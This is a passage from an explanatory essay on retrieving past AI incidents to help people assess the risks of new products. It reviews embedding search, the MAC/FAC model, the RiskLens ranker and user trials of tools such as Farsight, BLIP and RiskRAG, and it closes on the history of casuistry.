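An assessor who doubts her memory can paste a description of the maths tutor into a search tool. Most of these tools convert each text into a list of numbers and return the cases whose numbers are closest to the description's. They can search thousands of cases in seconds, but, like people, they often favour cases that superficially resemble the target.

### Text embeddings and cosine similarity

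A keyword search finds a case only if it shares words with the query, so a search for "pupil" may miss a report about a "student". An *embedding* avoids this problem. It is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network produces from a text. Training adjusts the network until texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The software then compares two lists, a and b, by their *cosine similarity*:

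cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions matter. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The software can compute the embedding of every case in advance, so each search needs only some quick arithmetic.

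In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the AI Incident Database, whose editors link each new report by hand to the incident it describes. They used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. The best embedding model, after extra training on part of the data, put the correct incident among its top three suggestions 98% of the time, compared with 58% for a standard keyword method.

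Two reports of the same event share names, places and odd details. In one incident in the data, for example, a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, a detail few other incidents share. An editor matching reports of the same event needs this surface similarity. The assessor of the maths tutor needs a different event with a similar cause, and Russo and colleagues accept that their method may overlook causal mechanisms that a report does not spell out. The 98% figure therefore does not measure how often a search about a maths tutor would find the companion chatbot.

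Embeddings capture some structure. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), the true analogy had a higher cosine similarity score than the false one in 78% of 18 problems, while people averaged 84.7%. But the two scores were often nearly the same, and the embeddings failed on different problems from the ones people found hard.

An ordinary embedding represents a story's topic, characters and plot in a single list of numbers, so a striking topic can outweigh the plot. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), an entry in a contest on story similarity, gives an example. Ordinary embeddings rated a story about a zombie outbreak in a laboratory as much closer to the original because both stories shared the word "zombie" and its theme. People had chosen a story about an outcast office worker who takes drastic steps to change his position.

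### What a cheap first stage throws away

The MAC/FAC model, which Gentner's group proposed to explain how one thing reminds people of another, is also a design for search software. Forbus, Gentner and Law built it as a working program in *MAC/FAC* (1994). The researchers first wrote each story in a formal notation of objects, attributes and relations, because the program does not read ordinary text.

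The first stage reduces each description to a *content vector*, a count of how often each attribute and relation appears. For example, a description of the solar system and one of the atom each mention mass twice, attraction once and revolving once, but only the first mentions temperature and only the second mentions electric charge. Calculated from the researchers' full published counts, the cosine similarity of the two vectors is about 0.69. The counts don't record who does what to whom, so a description in which the sun revolved around the planet would have the same content vector.

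The program keeps the best match and any others that score within 10% of it. The second stage runs the structure-mapping engine on these matches and selects from the results in the same way.

Forbus and colleagues tested the program on nine of the sets of stories that include Karla the hawk. They stored four variants of each story, 36 in all, and searched with each of the nine originals. Their averages correspond to these totals over the nine searches:

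| Relation of the stored story to the original | Passed the first stage | Passed both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Similar characters and plot | 7 | 7 |
| Similar characters, different plot | 7 | 4 |
| Similar plot, different characters | 3 | 2 |
| Similar events only | 2 | 0 |
| From a different set | 12 | 2 |

Each search was meant to find one story with a similar plot but different characters, the same kind of match as the companion chatbot is for the maths tutor. The first stage discarded six of these nine stories and the second stage discarded one of the remaining three, so most of the losses happened before any comparison of structure. The second stage also let through four stories with the wrong plot, because it could choose only from the stories that the first stage had passed on.

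The results depended heavily on the width of the first filter. When it kept only matches within 1% of the best score, the program never retrieved a story that shared only its plot, whatever the setting of the second stage. Widths of 10% and 20% reproduced the human pattern. At 30% and above, the program usually retrieved plot-only matches at least as often as stories that shared only characters, and at the widest settings it also retrieved irrelevant stories.

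Forbus and colleagues counted the wide settings as failures because they wanted to model human memory. A risk assessor has no reason to do that, and should prefer a wide filter if she has enough computing time for the second stage. On the researchers' computer, the first stage took about 0.002 seconds per comparison and the second, structural matching, took about four seconds. At those speeds, comparing a new case with a library of 2,000 would take about four seconds in the first stage, but more than two hours if every case went through the second. Computers are much faster now, but a fast first stage is still useful for the same reason.

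### Matching by intended use

Another way to improve the matches is to change the text before the search. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), published on the AI Incident Database's blog in August 2026, describes a method of this kind. Trustible, which sponsors the database and employs Kornilova, developed the method to link past incidents with the AI systems its customers use.

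Kornilova and colleagues call the vendor or model name the least reliable way to link cases, though it is the most obvious. A widely used model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications. If the maths tutor runs on a popular language model, a search for that model might return invented citations in a court filing and faulty computer code. The search can also miss relevant cases, because a system built on a different model may carry the same risk. It would miss the companion chatbot that teenagers came to rely on if another vendor made it.

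The authors compare intended uses instead. Neither kind of document makes this easy. An incident report describes a failure and often says little about what the system was for, while a company's own record describes the purpose among details of data handling, controls and review status. Companies also keep parts of these records confidential. The method therefore works in three steps:

1. For each incident, a language model writes a short statement of purpose that somebody could plausibly have written before the system went into use.
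2. For each planned use, it reduces the company's record to a similar statement.
3. The software embeds the statements and ranks the incidents by similarity.

The method resembles an existing search technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings, in which a language model writes a plausible answer to a question and the software then looks for documents similar to that answer. The technique searches with an answer because answers tend to resemble one another more than they resemble questions. In the paper's example, the method can find an incident in which a coding assistant produced unlicensed code for a company that plans to use a different coding assistant.

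An earlier project by McGregor and Nikiforos Pittaras had people work out the goals of the AI systems in the database, which was slow and speculative. Automation makes the work faster, but it is still speculative. Kornilova and colleagues warn that the model may misstate a system's purpose. They also warn that finding no match is not evidence of safety, partly because the database over-represents events that attracted attention. Their post explains the method but does not measure how well it works.

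Intended use is a better basis for matching cases than the vendor's name when harm arises from a system doing its intended job, as when a hiring model reproduces past discrimination. It helps less when harm arises from a use that nobody intended. The maths tutor is meant to help pupils practise mathematics, and the companion chatbot is meant to provide conversation. These descriptions have little in common, and neither covers the possibility that a lonely teenager may confide in anything that remembers her. A search by intended use would probably return other tutors. The rewriting removes the brand but gives more weight to the type of product, which is also a surface feature.

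### The RiskLens ranker

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, present a search tool that compares named features as well as text. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads each description and assigns one value for each of eight features:

- technology type and model class
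- application domain, deployment setting and scale of operation
- target user group, interaction modality (such as text or voice) and output type

Each feature has between 16 and 32 permitted values. A product and an incident either have the same value or they don't, with nothing in between. The ranker then calculates a score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × s + b)

Here m₁ is 1 if the first feature matches and 0 if it does not, and the other m terms work the same way. Each β is a weight that the ranker learns, s is the cosine similarity of the two texts after an adjustment that the ranker also learns, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents. The tool shows the top five incidents by default, and a language model then writes an explanation of how each might apply. The model does not reorder the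 incidents, so the tool has no second stage like that of MAC/FAC.

To train the ranker's weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including contextual relevance and factual accuracy. The ranker learned to predict each pair's average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One of the six criteria was "application domain match", so coming from the same field raised a pair's rating whether or not the incident was instructive.

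The researchers compared RiskLens with a simpler method that ranked incidents by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For 50 products not used to train the RiskLens ranker, GPT-4o chose the more relevant of the two incidents that the methods had placed at the same rank, without being told which method had produced which. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, all later than the training data, it chose the top RiskLens incident 128 times (85.3%). RiskLens kept its advantage even though the share of products classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%.

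Some of RiskLens's choices look sensible. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it suggested an incident in which users of Character AI, a companion chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. The simpler text search suggested a dispute over the images used to train Adobe Firefly. The text search did better for a business tool that prompts urgent interventions. It found a case in which an insurer's AI cut off patients' care, while RiskLens suggested a complaint about ChatGPT's use of conversation data.

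Tang and colleagues later added 13 features that participants in a user study had suggested, including harm category, failure mechanism, safeguards present and vulnerable groups affected. GPT-4o chose the expanded ranker over the simpler method in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). The researchers had also added criteria from the same user study to GPT-4o's instructions, so the increase from the original 86.2% could come from the ranker, the new criteria or both.

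A more basic limitation is that all three rates depend on GPT-4o, which assigned the original features, rated the training pairs and decided the comparisons. RiskLens had an advantage with GPT-4o as the judge because it had learned from 40,000 of GPT-4o's ratings, while the simpler method had learned from none. One author judged 50 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, and a second author verified those judgements. This is some reassurance that GPT-4o judged relevance well, though neither checker was independent of the project.

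The rates therefore measure how relevant an incident seems, not whether it helps anyone foresee harm. To test that, researchers could take products that later caused harm and check whether the ranker, using only earlier incidents, would have pointed to that harm.

### A worked ranking for the maths tutor

The published weights of the expanded ranker show how it would treat a surface match and a structural match. The following example, which Tang and colleagues did not run, applies their weights to two invented incidents and assumes that both texts are equally similar to the description of the maths tutor. In the first, a school's homework chatbot gave pupils wrong answers. In the second, teenagers confided in a companion chatbot that stored their conversations, and other people later read them.

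| Feature that matches the maths tutor | Weight | School chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment setting | 0.839 | 0.839 | – |
| Application domain | 0.823 | 0.823 | – |
| Technology type | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Scale of operation | 0.774 | 0.774 | – |
| Harm category | 0.561 | – | 0.561 |
| Failure mechanism | 0.356 | – | 0.356 |
| Safeguards present | 0.206 | – | 0.206 |
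| Vulnerable groups affected | 0.193 | – | 0.193 |
| Total | | 3.227 | 2.107 |

The school chatbot ranks first, although the companion chatbot matches on more features and is the only one that shows the risk posed by the tutor's memory. The example favors the companion chatbot, since an incident at a school would probably match on vulnerable groups too.

Text similarity could not reverse the order. Its weight is 0.501, and two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so it could close at most 1.002 of the 1.120 gap. The 13 new features together carry less weight (3.024) than the four that the school chatbot matches. If the library held five incidents like the school chatbot, the companion chatbot would not appear in the default list.

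An assessor who reads far enough down the list will still find the warning, but one looking for reasons to approve the tutor might stop at the school products and conclude that it poses only the same modest, familiar problems.

The companion chatbot's score also depends on information that the assessor may not have. An incident has a known harm category and often a known failure mechanism, but the maths tutor has not harmed anyone yet, so a person or a language model has to guess what harm it might cause before the search begins. If the guess is "exposure of private information", the companion chatbot matches. If the guess is "wrong answers", the companion chatbot's score loses 0.561 and 0.356 and drops to 1.190. The search therefore works best for an assessor who has already thought of the harm that she hopes it will reveal. She could reduce this circularity by repeating the search with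 each harm category, but she would have a longer list to read.

### Whether language models match by structure

A language model can also read two cases in full and compare them directly, which might supply the structural second stage that these tools lack. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that small models are poor at this and large ones are much better.

*Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used short stories that illustrate proverbs. Each question presented one story and two candidate matches, only one of which illustrated the same proverb. Two small models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, chose correctly 52% to 79% of the time when the right answer resembled the original story on the surface. When it did not, they scored 41% to 52%, no better than guessing.

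The researchers also had software split the stories into events, pair the events by cosine similarity and choose the candidate with the better overall mapping. When the right answer looked different from the original story, this method chose it only 24% of the time using events that Qwen3 had extracted, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Surface similarity led it to the wrong story. Accuracy rose to 46%, still no better than guessing, when Qwen3 first restated each event in general terms, so that "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload".

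Unlike rewriting an incident by intended use, restating it this way keeps what happened. A case library could store a line such as "a person confides in a tool that remembers her, and someone else reads the record" beside each full report and search those lines. This should help in much the same way that relational labels helped people in Jamrozik and Gentner's experiments, though nobody in these studies tried it on AI incidents.

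*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova et al., 2026) describes the contest that produced the zombie example. Entrants had to decide which of two plot summaries was closer to a third in its theme, course of action and outcome. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was right 67% of the time when it read the summaries, as was the best of the organisers' embedding baselines. Word overlap scored 56%. These figures understate what the methods can do, because the organisers kept only questions on which two language models had disagreed. The organisers estimate that a single human annotator would be right 78% of the time. In a pilot without that filter, language models did very well and people were only slightly better.

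*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of proverb stories and found that larger models did far better. The task was to rank candidate stories by how closely they paralleled a given one. A score of 1 means that every true parallel ranked above every other story. Cosine similarity of embeddings from a Llama model scored 0.32, and small Llama models that read the candidates scored 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, read 20 candidates at a time and scored 0.82. Llama's embeddings are not designed for search, so a specialised embedding model might narrow the gap. Still, the large models clearly used more than surface similarity.

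That result makes it practical to widen the first stage or drop it. At 20 incidents per prompt, a large model could process the whole RiskLens library in 102 prompts. Tang and colleagues chose a trained ranker partly because the library was too long for a single prompt to the model available at the time, and they mention reordering a shortlist with a language model as a possible extension. However, the proverb stories are an easier test than incident reports. They average about 66 tokens (roughly 50 words) and each makes one point, whereas an incident report can be long and its cause disputed.

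A model that finds the right case may still use it badly. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examined the inner workings of language models and found that they often had as much trouble applying a relation to a new situation as recognising it. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, tested a similar problem with business cases. They gave 199 business students and GPT-4, an older model, two stories and two problems, with each story relevant to one problem. One pair was about splitting a force and bringing it together again, as in the tumour puzzle, and the other was about the mistake of drawing lessons only from survivors.

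GPT-4 almost never missed a relevant story but often applied the wrong one because of a surface resemblance, while the students missed many relevant stories but seldom applied a wrong one. Puranam and colleagues suggest that organisations let the software propose analogies and have people judge them. This safeguard is weaker when the software proposes a reassuring precedent, because an assessor who wants to approve the maths tutor has little incentive to look for the difference that would rule the precedent out.

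## Trials of case libraries with people assessing harms

Finding a relevant incident may not help an assessor if she has already thought of the harm or does not see how it relates to her product. Several research groups have given people case libraries, or tools built on them, and recorded what difference they made. The trials are small and did not all measure the same thing.

The easiest outcome to measure is how many harms people list. It is harder to measure whether they list harms that are more likely, more severe or less obvious. Assessors ultimately want a list that includes the harms that later occur. A longer list is not necessarily better, since people can lengthen it by copying every incident they read.

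### How many harms people list

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who build AI applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model in ordinary language. Farsight compares the embedding of the user's prompt with those of reports in the AI Incident Database and shows the closest reports in a side panel. The panel also shows possible uses and harms of the application, which a language model generates. The full version adds a diagram that branches from uses to the people affected and then to harms, and users can edit or extend it. A lighter version, Farsight Lite, omits the diagram.

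The researchers tested both versions with 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts, half of them software engineers. Participants first had up to ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list the harms of a classifier that detects toxic text, using one of three randomly assigned aids: Farsight, Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for thinking about harm with a published list of 20 categories of harm. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser without help, to test whether they had learned anything they could use on their own.

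The 14 people who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and the 14 who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. The 14 who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Wang and colleagues tested whether each change differed from zero, but not whether the changes differed from each other. They suspect that the guide took so much effort that three of its users had little energy left for the last task. If so, the tools' advantage came partly from being less tiring.

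In a further comparison, 28 of the participants each used one version of Farsight and the guide on different tasks. They listed about four more harms with Farsight or Farsight Lite than with the guide. But the tools let them export harms written by the language model and keep those they agreed with, so some of the extra harms were not their own ideas. The unaided lists are better evidence of learning, but participants wrote them immediately after using the tools, and an article summariser is a lot like an email summariser. In the experiments on analogy, a delay and a change of setting removed most of the benefit of having read a useful story, and the same could happen here.

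Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested *BLIP*, a catalogue of past cases without generated harms. It contains about 5,700 short summaries of undesirable consequences of digital technology, including technology that does not use AI. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the summaries, at first from articles in four technology magazines, and labelled each with one of ten aspects of life, such as health or politics.

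Nine computer scientists took part in the first study. Three worked on social media, three on voice assistants and three on virtual reality. They listed undesirable consequences of the technology they worked on, first from memory, then with web searches and finally with BLIP. The researchers counted a consequence only at the stage where it first appeared.

| Stage | Average time (minutes) | New consequences | Aspects of life covered |
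|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 7.52 | 6.11 | 4.11 |
| Web search | 8.23 | 3.88 | 2.78 |
| BLIP | 10.52 | 7.00 | 5.00 |

Everyone went through the stages in this order, which should have put BLIP at a disadvantage because participants had already used up their most obvious answers. It still produced the most new ones. No group spent the third stage on more searching, so the study can't show exactly how many of the seven would have turned up without BLIP. Probably few would have, since all nine participants gave up searching before their 15 minutes ran out.

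The more serious doubt is that participants could have raised the count by writing down consequences described on BLIP's cards. The result shows that the catalogue contained many consequences that specialists had not thought of, or at least had not listed, but not that the specialists became better at foreseeing the effects of something new.

A second study came closer to risk assessment. Six doctoral students used BLIP to look for consequences relevant to their own projects, and bookmarked an average of 7.67 articles in about 13 minutes. One student, who was building a model that took account of users' preferences, had not expected this feature to have consequences. An article about voice assistants suggested that too much personalisation might reduce people's creativity, and the student thought the team should consider this. The warning carried over from one product to the other because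 both involved personalisation. This is only one anecdote, and the study did not compare BLIP with anything else. All six thought BLIP would be useful to others in their field, but only four thought it useful for their own project and only three planned to use it again.

### What the past cases contributed

Participants in the Farsight trial liked the incident panel less than the tool's other features. Some said the incidents had little to do with their prompts, and others did not want to spend time reading articles. Ten people who had helped with the design had reacted similarly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the idea of showing related incidents 3.3 on average and the idea of generating possible uses 4.1.

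An incident of bias in sentiment analysis software, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, often appeared beside the toxicity classifier. It was a good match because both kinds of software score people's language and can score some groups unfairly. Some participants saw this quickly and began to think about bias in the classifier, while others overlooked the incident. The retrieval tool had found a useful case, but participants still had to map it onto the classifier, and people often fail to do this when two cases look different.

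One application in the trial was a maths tutor that only answered mathematical questions. The panel showed articles about chatbots that make up facts, which two participants found too general to be useful. The articles were a reasonable warning about wrong answers, but an assessor whose tutor also stored what pupils confided would have learned nothing from them about what happens to that information.

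Both versions of Farsight showed incidents together with generated uses and harms, so the trial can't separate their effects. Participants' later comments suggest that the generated material accounted for much of Farsight's effect. Several had adopted the tool's way of moving from uses to the people affected and then to harms, a sequence not found in news reports of incidents. In the first task, most had started from ways the software could fail, whereas in the last task more of them started from who would use it and for what. To find out what the incidents add, researchers would need to give some participants only incidents, some only generated harms, and some both.

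### Whether the lists are better

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of the harms. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity. Each harm was rated by three of the seven, who did not know which aid the participant had used. Average likelihood and severity ratings did not change significantly after participants used any of the three aids.

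The raters barely agreed with one another, however. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It averaged 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One participant had suggested that a wrong summary might harm a journalist's reputation, and the three raters rated the likelihood of this 1, 4 and 3 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the lists could have become noticeably better or worse without the averages showing it.

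The average can also stay the same when people make real progress. Someone who lists three more harms of the same average quality has probably listed a larger number of serious harms, and an assessor would accept a lower average to catch one severe harm she would otherwise have missed. But somebody then has to deal with a longer list. One participant felt scared and overwhelmed by so many possible harms without knowing how to address them, and another worried that such warnings might exhaust people's concern and displace more effective work.

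Scoring was much more consistent in the trial reported in *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). RiskRAG is a system that writes a report on the risks of an AI model. The researchers built it from 2,672 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database. It gives higher priority to risks that have already led to an incident. In a preliminary study, 50 developers saw both a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred the report. They rated it clearly higher for its range of risks and its advice on reducing them, but not significantly higher for relevance to the task, which was about a chatbot for screening job applicants.

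The main study had 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals choose between two AI models for a media task such as writing subtitles. They first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a past incident and the risks of both models, reconsidered their choice and explained it. Each participant did this twice with different pairs of models, once using RiskRAG reports and once using ordinary model cards. Three of the researchers scored the explanations, and their agreement was about 0.8 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa.

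Developers and designers identified more risks and gave better explanations after reading the RiskRAG reports, and developers also proposed more ways to reduce the risks. Media professionals improved too, but not by a statistically significant amount. These results are better evidence of quality than the Farsight ratings, although the researchers scored only how well participants argued for their choice of model. They deliberately picked models of similar merit, so there was no correct choice and the results can't show whether participants chose better.

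The study also doesn't show how much the past cases helped. Participants read about an incident in both conditions, so this can't explain why they did better with RiskRAG. For the subtitles, the incident involved a speech recognition system that had invented violent language during pauses. RiskRAG's reports drew on other incidents, but they also drew on model cards, and they suggested remedies and showed the risks in a coloured grid that many participants liked.

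Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens, the tool that ranks incidents by matching features, by asking participants to judge their own work. They recruited 21 people familiar with AI, mostly graduate students and researchers. Each participant chose or invented a product and drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks. Participants then explored the incidents that RiskLens recommended, along with generated scenarios, risk scores and suggested remedies, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, which included completeness, rigour and feasibility.

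This result is unsurprising, because participants had spent longer on the revised plans and knew which plans came after the tool. No control group revised its plans without RiskLens, and no independent rater assessed the plans, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews are more informative. One participant had started from a "gut feeling" about a risk and found that the incident descriptions could justify the rating, which made the decision "feel more defensible".

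A past case can also make a bad decision feel defensible. Another participant in the RiskLens study reasoned that the risk scores should change because the incidents were real. That is sensible if the participant had thought the harm impossible. But one real incident does not show how often the harm occurs, and a vivid report could easily lead someone to overestimate its likelihood.

Confidence also changed in opposite directions in the two studies. Participants were more confident in their plans after using RiskLens. In the RiskRAG study, developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice of model after reading about the risks. The drop was larger with RiskRAG than with ordinary model cards, but that difference could be due to chance. Rao and colleagues interpret the lower confidence as a sign of more careful thought, and some participants' comments support this interpretation.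 Neither study could establish how confident people should have been, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was an improvement.

### Whether examples narrow people's thinking

Research on design gives reason to worry about showing people examples at all. In *design fixation*, an unconscious bias leads a designer to explore only part of what is possible. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias to earlier experience, knowledge or assumptions, and says it shows when people's designs share features with examples they have seen. An assessor who has just read five incidents about wrong answers might likewise list five more ways the maths tutor could give wrong answers.

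*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research, which goes back to Jansson and Smith (1991). Examples make certain surface features easy to remember, and designers then copy those instead of the features that made the example work. When entrants in design contests can see the leading entries, the average quality is higher but the designs are less original. Telling people to produce more varied ideas has little effect once they have settled into a line of thought.

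Copying does less damage in risk assessment than in design, where originality is part of the aim. An assessor who copies a harm from an old incident has done her job if the harm applies to her product. But the harms she copies may keep her from thinking of others.

BLIP seemed to have the opposite effect. Six of its nine users kept mainly to their own research interests until they opened the catalogue. One, who had published several papers on social media and mental health, listed loneliness and poor body image from memory, then found depression and schizophrenia by searching the web. With BLIP, the participant added privacy, the economy, automated accounts, free speech and personal relationships. The participant's own expertise had caused the fixation, and the examples helped to overcome it.

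The averages are less impressive than this example. New consequences covered 5.00 aspects of life with BLIP and 4.11 from memory, but people also listed more consequences with BLIP, and a longer list will usually cover more aspects. If each consequence fell at random into one of the ten aspects, the expected number of aspects covered by n consequences would be:

10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives about 4.7 aspects for the 6.11 consequences from memory and 5.2 for the 7.00 from BLIP. By this rough calculation, which Pang and colleagues did not make, the longer list alone would account for about half of the increase in aspects.

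The cards' labels may account for some of the rest. Each card has a coloured heading that names an aspect of life, and users can filter the catalogue by aspect. Seeing the heading "Politics" may prompt a person to think about politics, whatever the card describes. This could happen even when the label is wrong. In a test, GPT-3.5 chose the same aspect as the researchers for only 38% of the articles. A plain list of the ten headings might also have widened people's thinking, but the study did not test one.

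BLIP's users had also written down everything they could think of before they saw any examples, so fixation could not remove those ideas from the list. An assessor who opens a library first lacks this protection, and the study can't show how she would fare. But she can easily copy the procedure by listing the maths tutor's possible harms from memory before she searches.

A classroom study suggests that the contents of a library can shift people's concerns as well as widen them. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) tried the database with 36 students in a graduate AI ethics course. Thirty of the students completed questionnaires both before and after. In an 80-minute class, each student explored a different page of ten incidents and answered questions about one of them. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database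 and submitted a report on it.

Two thirds of the students said the database made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it made them less so. The researchers also asked which value was most urgent in the use of AI. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability than before, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Feffer and colleagues suggest that this was because the database had so many reports of accidents and malfunctions, such as crashes of self-driving cars, and because the people responsible had seldom faced serious consequences.

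The study had no control group, and two of the researchers taught the course, so students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The study also did not test whether students became better at foreseeing harm. Feffer and colleagues welcome the shift, partly because surveys had found that the public puts safety ahead of fairness while AI practitioners do the reverse. But the same shift could make an assessment of the maths tutor worse, because the tutor is unlikely to cause a physical accident and the main question about its memory is privacy.

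Fixation can also affect a group without showing up in any one person's list. De Freitas and colleagues report that generative AI can make individuals more productive while the ideas of a whole industry become more alike. Similarly, a case library might help each of a company's reviewers list a wider range of harms, but if they all read the same incidents, they might all overlook the same harm. None of these trials measured how much participants' lists overlapped. The risk is probably greater with RiskLens's short ranked lists than with BLIP, which shuffles its cards by default.

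De Freitas and colleagues also describe a remedy for fixation that might suit case libraries, in which designers see successful examples altered to keep the essential elements but change the surface details. Restating incidents in general terms, which might improve searches, could therefore also reduce fixation, though none of these trials tested this.

### Harms that later occurred

The trials of Farsight, BLIP, RiskLens and RiskRAG did not check whether the harms people listed came about, and neither did the classroom studies. Most participants worked on imaginary applications or on a whole field of technology. The six students who used BLIP on real projects took part only once, and nobody followed their projects afterwards. The test of the RiskLens ranker on later products measured only how relevant the incidents seemed.

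A trial could measure this by having people assess real products before launch, some with a case library and some without, and then waiting to see which products cause harm. But serious harms are fairly rare and may take years to come to light. If one product in 20 caused a recorded harm within two years, a trial with 28 products, 14 in each group, would produce one or two harms, far too few to compare the groups. A trial with 1,000 products would produce about 50.

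A quicker test would use products that have already caused harm, as proposed for the RiskLens ranker. Participants could read a product description from before the launch, search only earlier cases and say what they expected to go wrong. This can work only if they have not heard of the harm. The same idea underlies attempts to check past cases against recent harms without participants.

Either kind of study would need to limit how many harms each participant could list. Someone who names 30 harms is more likely to include the right one than someone who names five, even if she has no better idea of what will go wrong. If every participant could name only five, a library would improve their results only if it helped them choose better harms to list. An assessor of the maths tutor, for example, would have to decide whether exposing pupils' confidences deserved a place on the list ahead of wrong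 answers, cheating or lost teaching jobs.

Researchers would also have to test clearance separately, because a library that helps people list harms might still lead them to approve the wrong products. None of these trials gave participants a chance to make that mistake. Farsight and BLIP users listed harms, and participants in the main RiskRAG study had to choose one of two models. In the preliminary RiskRAG study, participants wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model, so the researchers had already decided the conclusion. A trial of clearance could give assessors a product known to have caused harm, along with a library that includes a similar but harmless product, and count how many assessors approve the harmful one.

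## Casuistry and paradigm cases in clinical ethics

*Casuistry*, the practice of comparing cases to settle hard moral questions, is centuries old, while case libraries for AI have existed for only a few years. Hospital ethicists revived casuistry in the 1980s. A casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, one whose right answer nearly everyone accepts, and works outward to more doubtful cases. A company reviewer who checks a new AI project against earlier decisions uses much the same method, usually without knowing that philosophers have long argued about whether it works.

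### From the confessional to the hospital

Catholic priests had to judge how serious a sin was and what penance it deserved. Between about 1550 and 1650, theologians, many of them Jesuits, wrote large collections of cases to guide these judgments. Tallmon (2001) remarks in *Casuistry* that the theologians never explained their method and "simply went to work".

The authorities often disagreed about a case. In the 1570s, the Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina proposed a rule for such cases, later called *probabilism*. It allowed a person to follow any "probable" opinion, one supported by good reasons or a respected authority, even if the opposite opinion was more probable. Its defenders argued that a doubtful law binds nobody, and the rule protected anxious people from severe confessors. But a determined reader could find some authority in favour of almost anything. In the loosest version,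 which critics called *laxism*, one favourable opinion was enough, however many theologians disagreed.

A reviewer who searched hundreds of past decisions until she found one that approved something like the maths tutor would be reasoning in the same way. Probabilism had stricter rivals. Probabiliorists told people to follow the better supported opinion, and tutiorists told them to take the morally safer side when in doubt.

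The French mathematician Blaise Pascal ridiculed the casuists in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). In one of his examples, a gentleman has been challenged to a duel. The Church forbids duelling but permits self-defence, so the casuists allow him to go to the appointed field intending only to take a walk, and to defend himself if he is attacked. The new description moves the meeting from a forbidden paradigm to a permitted one without changing any fact about it. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 lax propositions, and "casuistry" came to mean clever excuse-making.

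Albert Jonsen, an ethicist and former Jesuit, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that its problems had come from misuse. Both men had worked with a national commission that the US Congress set up in 1974 to recommend rules for research on human subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* summarises Toulmin's account, in which the members agreed fairly easily even on difficult cases, although they disagreed deeply about moral theory. Toulmin began to wonder what their appeals to principle had achieved.

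This is a participant's recollection, and commission members have other reasons to agree, such as the need to finish a report. The commission also published the Belmont Report, which sets out three general principles for research, so its members could agree on some principles too.

Some AI researchers have nevertheless taken up Toulmin's hope. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes collections of cases for aligning AI systems, and acknowledges casuistry's reputation for manipulation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says this work aims for agreement on particular cases where people would struggle to agree on broader principles. Both papers address how an AI system should behave, rather than how to predict the harm a deployment will do.

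### The method, step by step

Jonsen developed a version for hospitals with the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* compares it to the routine that medical students learn for examining a new patient. Combined with the fuller account that Jonsen published in 1991, which Tallmon explains, it has four steps:

1. **Sort the facts under four topics.** These are medical indications (what is wrong and what treatment can achieve), the patient's preferences, quality of life, and context, such as family, law and cost. Each topic leads to further questions. Under preferences, for example, the ethicist asks whether the patient understands the choice and whether anyone is putting pressure on her.
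2. **Find the maxims in conflict.** A maxim is a short, rule-like saying, such as "do no harm".
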